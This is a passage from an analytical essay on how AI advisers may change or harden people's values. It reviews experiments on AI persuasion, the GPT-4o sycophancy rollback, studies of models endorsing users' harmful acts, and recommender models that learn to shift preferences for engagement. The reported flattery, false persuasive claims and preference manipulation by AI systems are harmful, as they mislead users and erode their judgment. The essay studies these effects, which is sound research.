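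Finally, reformers start from values that people already hold. The first antislavery movements appealed to the Gospel, and Quakers could draw on their hostility to violence. If some earlier influence had wiped out these convictions, the abolitionists would have had much less to appeal to, which is a strong reason to protect inherited values. But Christians had used the same scriptures to defend slavery for well over a thousand years. The abolitionists also needed the freedom to read them differently, and a commitment that fixed the accepted reading would have taken that freedom away.

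### Whether the next change will be an improvement

Historians can show that values might have developed differently and that confident societies have made terrible moral mistakes. Finding a trend that people could rely on is much harder. Robert Wiblin asked Brown whether countries tend to care more about harm and fairness as they grow richer and better educated. Brown doubted that any such law exists. The wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and a century later European powers used the fight against slavery as an excuse to colonize Africa.

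People also judge past changes by the values those changes gave them. If slavery had survived, people today might be relieved that the abolitionists failed.

Even if human values had reliably improved in the past, that would be a weak guide to how AI will affect them. Abolition took decades of public argument in which slave owners, churches, manufacturers and rebels all had some influence on the result. An AI adviser could change what millions of people value through private conversations, without anyone having to win a public argument.

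## Controlled experiments on what AI persuasion changes

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate how strongly they agree with a policy, spend about ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers have recorded tens of thousands of these conversations, and the results leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds. But the argument for early commitment depends on AI changing people's values, and very few of the experiments measured values.

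### Beliefs, attitudes, judgments and values

Marta's adviser could change her mind at four levels. It could convince her that cows call for their calves for days, which is a factual belief. It could win her support for a ban on separating calves early, which is a policy attitude. It could persuade her that her neighbour did wrong by taking a calf away on its first day, which is a moral judgment about one case. Or it could lead her to care about cows for their own sake, which is a value.

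A new belief can change both the attitude and the judgment without changing any value. So an increase in support for a ban, however large, doesn't show that participants' values changed. A change in values should also affect views on topics the AI never raised, such as what Marta thinks of zoos, but most experiments measure only views on the topic of the conversation.

### Political attitudes

In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted at least two months. Most of the large experiments since then have measured political attitudes instead.

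In the largest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved toward the AI's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them by almost 12. The researchers also measured what made the AI more persuasive:

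| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| New training by the developer (GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages alone changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly improved on a generic message, so the advantage of conversation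 may depend on how the AI uses it.

Making the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When prompted to rely on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 16 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong. But the false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

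Views about well-known politicians were harder to change. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 or 3 points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies instead of personality and when they gave specific evidence. Those backing right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

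A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs produced a shift of more than ten points. Scientific American also reported larger shifts in Canada and Poland than in the American presidential race. The Massachusetts shift may have been larger because voters had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, deep values might be even harder to move than opinions about Trump.

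AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for persuading people, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. After further coaching, the debaters could match it only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Those limits cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

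People were bad at judging these claims. Those whose partners said more false things were hardly more likely to suspect them of lying. The researcher who replied to Wei Dai had hoped that explicit reasoning would protect people from a persuasive AI, but in these conversations the AI seems to have persuaded people largely by giving them material to reason with.

That is also a reason to think most people's values stayed the same. In the 19-model experiments, telling the AI to frame its case in terms of moral values was less effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. People apparently took in new information, some of it false, and judged it by values they already had. However, the number of claims may also have swayed people who assumed that anyone with so much to say must have a strong case.

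### Actions

People's behaviour might be a better guide to their values than their survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A persuasive conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

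But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the attitudes of people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Much of its effect on behaviour therefore came from getting people to act on views they already held. Marta, too, might sell her herd because the adviser prompted her to act on a concern she'd always had.

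Talking with AI can also change consumer choices. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment with 576 Americans, people who talked with an animated AI character chose more sustainable products immediately afterwards than people who had a text chat or no conversation. In a later check, the clearest remaining difference was among those who had talked with a beluga whale character. Again, these choices don't show whether people had come to care more about the environment or had only been reminded that they already cared.

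### Writing assistants

AI can change opinions without openly arguing for anything. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

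Two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, followed in 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations". Most participants didn't notice it, and warning them made no difference.

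These experiments come closer than an open debate to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because participants thought they were writing down their own opinions. The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to offer. An assistant could influence people this way without anyone intending it.

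### Moral judgments

Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that people's answers to a moral dilemma followed ChatGPT's advice, even though its advice was inconsistent. A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that the advice influenced people even without an argument. It suggests that people find dilemmas burdensome and will take any advice that relieves them of the burden. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that reasons mattered more. AI advice that included reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained advice had less influence.

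Advice that people follow without being given reasons is more worrying than the political persuasion, because it gives them nothing to check. But people can follow advice about one dilemma without changing their values, just as they can when they follow a doctor's advice.

The best evidence of lasting moral influence comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, though it measured judgments of particular cases rather than values. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale when the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for a more lenient one. Both changes were still there two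 weeks later. Ratings of four other cases, which were paired with a neutral chat, hardly changed.

This result is hard to interpret because the chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when their first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison cases might not reveal this drift, because their average started near the middle and upward and downward shifts could cancel out. The researchers say that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have given a cleaner test. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which is some evidence against a deeper change in values.

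### Experiments that measure values

Few experiments have measured values directly, and those that do so over months are even harder to find. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, 200 Americans gave advice on three real dilemmas, including whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner likes where they live now. After each dilemma, they rated how much they resembled people with various goals, using questions from a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from each of their ratings, so that the scores showed which goals people put first.

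For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with reading, conversation shifted people's priorities toward personal goals by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, mainly because they gave more weight to goals such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, in the same half-hour session, the difference had disappeared.

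The AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone, so this supports Dai's worry about accidental influence. But the conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, which might account for some of the effect, and no group discussed the dilemma with another person. The paper found a change only in the values active during a single decision. It distinguishes these from a person's broader priorities, which usually change over years.

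Even a brief shift can matter if someone makes a binding decision before it fades. Marta, for example, might sign the papers to sell her herd that evening. Someone who commits to values early, after talking the commitment through with an AI, could also make a passing shift permanent.

Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer effects. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites a review of 25 experiments using methods such as asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a value. These produced small to medium changes, and one 30-minute exercise outside the review still had an effect four weeks later. An AI might change values as much or more if someone instructed it to, but this is a guess. The premise that AI will reshape people's values still rests mainly on extrapolation from its effects on their attitudes.

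### How long the effects last

Most of the effects that researchers have followed up became much smaller with time.

| Experiment | What changed | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | Policy attitudes | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third left after a month |
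| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Policy attitudes | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | 0.5 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale | At least as large after two weeks |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Value priorities | 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale | Undetectable by the next task |

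The longest of these follow-ups reached 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months. AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk by about 85%, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, AI also raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

This is some evidence against the third premise of the argument for early commitment, that people will not want to go back once AI has changed their values. After a single conversation about politics, people mostly went back to their earlier views without anyone persuading them to. But a new value may last longer if someone has built a life around it.

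### Whether experiments understate or overstate the risk

Marta talks with her adviser every evening for a year, and none of these experiments lasted nearly as long. Suppose one conversation moves her by 13 points and 2 of those points last, roughly as in the contest between AI and human experts. If the lasting effects add up, a dozen conversations would leave her 24 points from where she started. If later conversations only restore what had faded, she would never move much more than 13 points, and she would drift most of the way back once the conversations stopped.

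Studies of repeated conversations could show which of these happens, but there is little evidence so far. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations with AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. Participants reported how much their own opinions had changed. The study had no comparison group that went without these conversations, so it can't show how much of any change the AI caused.

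Experiments may also understate what personalization can do. Tailoring added less than half a point in the 19-model experiments, but the AI was given at most a participant's opening opinion, their explanation of it and nine facts such as their age and party. An adviser that stored a year of evening conversations with Marta would have a record of what makes her feel guilty and when. Future models may also be more persuasive, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that a developer can achieve this by changing a model's training, even without making it larger.

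On the other hand, the researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the 19-model experiments did show some interest of their own, since they could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. But few people may want to listen to a chatbot defend a tax policy without being paid. This matters less for an adviser like Marta's, which people consult because they want its help.

Most participants also heard only one side. Outside an experiment, Marta's brother and the dairy industry would argue the other side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that AI persuaded people less after they had heard that it was politically biased. But knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you doesn't fully protect you. Participants in the voter experiments knew this, and the chatbots still changed some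 minds (Nature Asia, 2025). Warnings didn't protect people from the biased writing assistants, perhaps because it is easier to discount someone else's argument than a sentence you have accepted as your own.

A direct test would give some people an AI adviser for a year and others none, measure both groups' values before and after, and check again a year later. To distinguish changes people endorse from corruption, the researchers would also have to explain to participants how the AI had influenced them and ask whether they accepted that influence. They could ethically run this experiment with an ordinary adviser, but could hardly justify it with one designed to corrupt people's values. Much of the evidence on deliberate corruption will therefore have to come from products people already use.

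## Everyday use: agreeable AI and the hardening of existing values

Most companies that sell AI assistants want customers to like the product and aren't trying to change anyone's values. Suppose Marta's adviser comes from such a company. When she tells it in January that a family without land is nothing, it praises her loyalty. When she wonders in March whether the calves suffer, it says anyone can see how much she cares about her animals. By December she is more certain than ever that she should keep the farm. Without the adviser, she would have asked her vet about the calves in March and sold the herd by the end of the year.

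Marta's values were the same in December as in January, but the adviser had a large influence on them, because without it they would have changed a lot. This is entrenchment, the hardening of values a person already holds, which makes changes she would endorse less likely. Early commitment is meant to guard against the opposite danger, that AI will draw people away from their values.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

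Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. It can arise from ordinary training without anyone intending it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highest-rated ones more likely. Part of the score often comes from a preference model, another AI system trained to predict which answers people like.

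Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally useful but blunter one 55% of the time. A preference model that has learned this will score the flattering answer slightly higher in every such pair. If nothing else affects the score, enough training will make the main model flatter people nearly always, even though they preferred flattery only 55% of the time. Developers also reward correct and safe answers, which can limit the flattery. But users usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they know how the advice will turn out.

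In April 2025 these restraints failed at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

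Users' approval also helped to hide the problem. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction and released the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

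OpenAI explained how the model had changed but didn't report whether a few days of its flattery had changed any users' beliefs or values.

### Certainty and quarrels

A sycophantic chatbot pushes people toward whatever they already think, unlike one that campaigns for a candidate, which pushes everyone the same way. *When the market asks no price* reports that on ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, models affirmed both sides in 48% of moral conflicts. If Marta and her brother each asked a model about their quarrel over the herd, both might feel vindicated.

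In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common such flattery is and how it affects people. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Using only posts that people had condemned was bound to make the models look lenient, but the models also endorsed plainly harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position.

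The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, comparing sycophantic replies with more critical ones. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Drop in willingness to repair the conflict |
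|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

In the live chat, the effect was about one point on a seven-point scale of how right people felt, and half a point on a scale of how willing they were to apologize or make amends. Neither a warm tone nor the label saying whether a human or an AI had written the reply made a detectable difference. The flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

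An earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggests one way this happens, since the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the dispute less often. Participants also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train on such ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments compared two kinds of AI with each other, so part of the gap may come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured only people's views of one quarrel, right after they had read or talked about it. Marta could become surer that she was right to shout at her brother without caring about him any less.

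Steve Rathje and colleagues studied attitudes more generally in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites as evidence that sycophancy makes people more confident. But they also found that sycophancy makes attitudes more extreme, which means it changes attitudes as well as making people more confident, even if the change is only further in the direction people already favoured.

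### Real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

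The severe rates in this table come from the summary that Anthropic published.

| What could go wrong | Severe potential | Usual course within a conversation | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI distorts the user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Escalates | 0.048% |
| The user hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Stays stable | None detected |
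| The user hands value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | Stays stable | 0.018% |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

The people who left moral judgments to the AI mostly asked about someone in their lives, or whether they themselves had done wrong. The AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely argued. Anthropic stresses that these users kept asking for verdicts, which the AI gave, and so weren't passive victims of manipulation.

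This fits entrenchment if the verdicts mostly confirm what the user already felt. But someone who asks an AI every night whether her brother is selfish may also be adopting its idea of selfishness, and her values could then drift toward the AI's. The ratings don't distinguish between these possibilities. The blank in the last column also doesn't show that nobody's values changed, because the team could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. They would have missed a user who was happy with her new values or her hardened old ones.

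The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having made a judgment or taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and felt at once that "it wasn't me". But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave above-average ratings.

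The case for committing to values early assumes that people won't want to go back once AI has changed their values. People who sent what the AI wrote often did want to go back, but most of those who had adopted its false beliefs didn't, and a new value might be more like those beliefs.

Training on approval doesn't always make models more disempowering or sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers and had a standard preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the replies overall. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of models. Yet disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, and the company can't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or which users left ratings.

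### Feedback loops between models and users

Agreement could also harden opinion across a population. Suppose Marta tells her AI adviser that calves forget their mothers within a day. The company trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version repeats the claim to her. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes surer, without noticing that she is counting her own opinion twice. The version after that learns from her greater confidence.

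Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop goes wrong. In their mathematical model, one AI and many users try to estimate an unknown number from imperfect observations. The users never talk to each other, but each learns from the AI and the AI learns from all of them. Each side gives the other's opinion a certain weight, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The outcome depends on this product:

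number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

The group finds the truth if the product is below 1, but if it is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer, however much evidence it collects. With 100 users, the group fails if the weights are just above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources, both of which would help the group find the truth. It also concerns a question with a right answer, so an anti-realist can apply it to values only by analogy.

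The team then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who knew only what those 100 thought. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models told to consult an expert. Real people also have friends, newspapers and their own experiences, so they may be harder to sway.

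Finally, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

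Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they value, because a user who stops asking about religion may have found someone they would rather ask.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it involves drift as well as entrenchment. For a divided population to end up agreeing, many people have to change their minds before the group's opinion can harden, and some of the simulated people did switch sides. Smaller loops may also strengthen a bias instead of just preserving it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which repeated exchanges between people and AI amplified biases.

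### Advisers that hold people to their old values

An adviser can keep people as they are without flattering them. Nora Ammann, who devised the cases of Daniel and Elsa, explains this by extending the philosopher Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. For example, a school that measures learning by grade averages can compare students easily. But teachers and students start to focus on whatever raises the average, and they gradually stop noticing curiosity and wisdom, which it doesn't record. They then struggle to correct the measure because they no longer see what it leaves out.

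Ammann thinks that AI could spread this effect to much of life. A person who reads job applications may discover halfway through that she wants a quality the advertisement never mentioned. Software that applies the original criteria will reject candidates who have that quality but don't meet those criteria. An assistant that picks a man's hobbies to suit his present values may keep him from anything that could give him new ones. For example, an assistant that knew Daniel's tastes would never have sent him to a jazz concert. Ammann counts this as a harm because it takes away part of people's freedom to shape their own lives. She describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it operates.

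*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of something similar. Users adjust their values as circumstances change, while an assistant pulls each user back toward its record of what that user valued before. With the model's standard settings, the formula puts users 20 time steps behind the changing circumstances without an assistant and 40 with one. If the assistant updates its record ten times as fast, the lag shrinks to 22. Sycophancy makes the lag harder to escape, because users who can't tell that the record is out of date keep relying on it. The model assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, so it can't show whether catching up would be morally good.

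Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that a record that updates quickly creates a different problem. Lang imagines an adviser that has one picture of who its user is and another of who she wants to be, and recommends whatever would bring her closer to the second. A lapsed vegetarian asks whether she should eat the meat her host has cooked. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have really changed, or she may be making excuses because the food smells good.

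Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds people to the values they started with, which may block real growth. Early value commitment takes this approach with everyone at once. An adviser that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever people say now and indulges every weak moment, as a sycophantic adviser would.

Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user both have to give reasons. The adviser might ask the woman what she used to believe, what has changed, and whether she has stuck to her diet before when it was this hard. It asks for stronger reasons when a change is sudden, large and unexplained. If her answers don't settle the question, it leaves its pictures as they are for now. It also has to justify its own doubts, and it never stops her from eating the meat.

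This is a promising answer to flattery, but it favours people who can explain themselves. The man who came to love jazz while cleaning a club could have said little more than that the music had grown on him. Lang also accepts that users may believe what an adviser tells them about themselves and then grow to fit the description. And people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the AI that agreed with them, so a company whose adviser asks awkward questions might lose customers to one whose adviser praises them.

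### Whether people harden or drift

Flattery can also gradually lead people to views they would once have rejected. Marta complains one evening that her brother is careless with money, and the adviser agrees. The next evening she treats this as settled and adds that he has never cared about the family, and the adviser agrees again. By summer she thinks family loyalty is a trap, which would have shocked her in January. At each step, the adviser only endorsed what she had just said.

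Something like this does happen with beliefs. In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting reality, the distortion grew as the AI confirmed what users said and they built on it, sometimes until they believed that relatives, coworkers and intelligence services were conspiring together. The withdrawn GPT-4o update also shows that a system can encourage a passing mood at the expense of a settled value, for example by validating the anger of someone who normally values patience.

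The evidence weakly suggests that everyday AI more often entrenches people's values than shifts them. In the experiments, agreeable AI mostly made people surer of what they already thought, and in real conversations, requests for moral verdicts usually stayed stable. The clearest cases of step-by-step movement were rare and concerned beliefs. But none of these studies followed anyone's values for months, so they could have missed slow drift or slow hardening.

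This weakens the premise that AI will reshape people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse, at least for assistants that nobody has told to persuade. It also makes committing riskier. If Marta's adviser keeps her from hearing the case against keeping the farm, a binding vow to keep it would stop her from acting on that case even if she heard it from her vet.

A defender of early commitment could reply that if AI will harden people's values anyway, they should choose which ones now, while they can still think clearly. This argument has some force for people with settled convictions who have hardly used AI. But Marta can stop using her adviser more easily than she can undo a binding commitment. If she commits after years of its praise, she will also lock in values that she holds more confidently than her reasons justify.

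Someone whose values are drifting may need help holding on to them, while someone whose values are hardening needs more disagreement. Marta's procedural vow, to take a month away from the adviser and consult her brother first, would help in both cases. Her brother could challenge a view the adviser had led her into, or one it had kept her from questioning.

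## Mathematical models that penalize changing a person's preferences

A month away from her AI adviser would help Marta, but it wouldn't change the adviser. Its makers could instead change what they reward it for, so that it gains nothing by changing her preferences, or is penalized for doing so. If this could be done well, people would have less need to commit to their values early, because the AI systems around them would put less pressure on those values.

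Researchers have built several mathematical models that penalize an AI system for changing a person's preferences. In these models, "preferences" usually means whatever determines how a person rates things at a given moment. That can include moods and factual beliefs as well as values, so a system that keeps someone's preferences steady may be preserving a value, a passing taste or a mistaken belief.

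### Why a system can gain by changing its user

A recommender, the software that picks which posts Omar sees on his phone, can show him posts about poker or gardening. He starts with a 0.5 chance of clicking on either. Seeing only poker raises his taste for it by 0.05 a step and lowers his taste for gardening by the same amount, while an even mix changes neither. The company trains the recommender to maximize clicks over ten steps.

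A balanced policy, which always shows an even mix, gets 0.5 clicks a step, or 5 over ten steps. A pushing policy, which shows only poker, gets 0.5 at the first step, 0.55 at the second and 0.95 at the tenth, or 7.25 in all. Pushing does better after the first step only because earlier posts have changed Omar's taste, and his clicks depend on his current taste. Training that rewards clicks over all ten steps therefore favours a recommender that pushes, even if nobody at the company cares whether he likes poker.

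The company could try rewarding only the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this isn't always enough. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method doesn't respond to it. In one test, a simple program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a whole point on the next turn. Programs trained only on their current reward almost always learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

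The team then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies at once and regularly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. With this layer, programs often learned to cooperate with their future selves. The reward had not changed, but the outer layer favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier moves.

The same thing happened in a simulated news service. The outer layer made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Some drift was certain, because the simulation was designed so that people grow more interested in whatever they see. But the extra drift came from a technical change in training, which supports Wei Dai's worry that AI could corrupt values by accident. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that another program would benefit from any change it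 had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

### Penalizing the change

A more direct remedy is to subtract something from the system's score whenever the user's preferences move away from a baseline. If Omar's baseline is the taste he would have under the balanced policy, it stays at 0.5. The pushing policy differs from it by 0 at the first step, 0.05 at the second and 0.45 at the tenth, which adds up to 2.25. The score is then:

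clicks − penalty weight × total difference from the baseline

With a penalty weight of 1, pushing scores 7.25 − 2.25 = 5, the same as the balanced policy. With a weight of 2, pushing scores 2.75, well below the balanced policy. At any weight below 1, the best policy is still to push as far as possible, so in this example a penalty that is slightly too small does not protect Omar at all.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of which items a recommender offered and which ones users picked. The model predicts how users' preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. They then train the new recommender by scoring each item against the user's current preferences, the preferences the user started with, and those the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items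 at random. The recommender learns to maximize the sum of these three scores, which favors items that a less influenced version of the user would also have liked.

They tried this on simulated users. The table gives the total each recommender earned under each of the three ways of judging its choices.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
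|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender led users to enjoy things that they would, on balance, have slightly disliked at the start. The penalty prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would accept it willingly. The higher scores in the lower two rows are less impressive than they look, because the recommender was trained to raise exactly those scores. They show that the method works as intended in a simulation where manipulation is rewarded, but not that users end up better off.

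### Choosing the baseline

Now suppose a colleague has started taking Omar to poker nights. On its own, his taste for poker will climb from 0.5 to 0.95 over the ten steps, and he would like to stop before it becomes a habit. The recommender could hold his taste at 0.5 by filling his feed with gardening, and it would still earn 5 clicks. But the baseline is the rising path his taste would have taken anyway, so holding it at 0.5 counts as a total difference of 2.25. With a penalty weight of 2, helping him scores 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Showing him an even mix and letting his taste drift also earns 5 clicks but has no penalty, so it scores 5. Raising the weight protected Omar before, but here it lowers the score for helping him even further.

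Using his starting preferences as the baseline would reverse these scores, and the recommender would help. But it would do just as much to stop him from coming to love singing if his colleague were taking him to a choir.

The choice of baseline also determines whether a model can detect entrenchment. If an agreeable adviser has kept Marta's values the same since January, a model that compares her current values with her January values will measure no influence. It will measure a large influence if it instead compares them with what she would have valued without the adviser.

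Nobody can observe that second baseline, so modellers need a substitute. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see everything on offer and choose freely from it. Instead, they use random recommendations, which at least aren't aimed at any outcome. But a random feed still influences users, and any forecast of how Omar would have changed by himself includes the influence of his colleague, advertisers and other apps.

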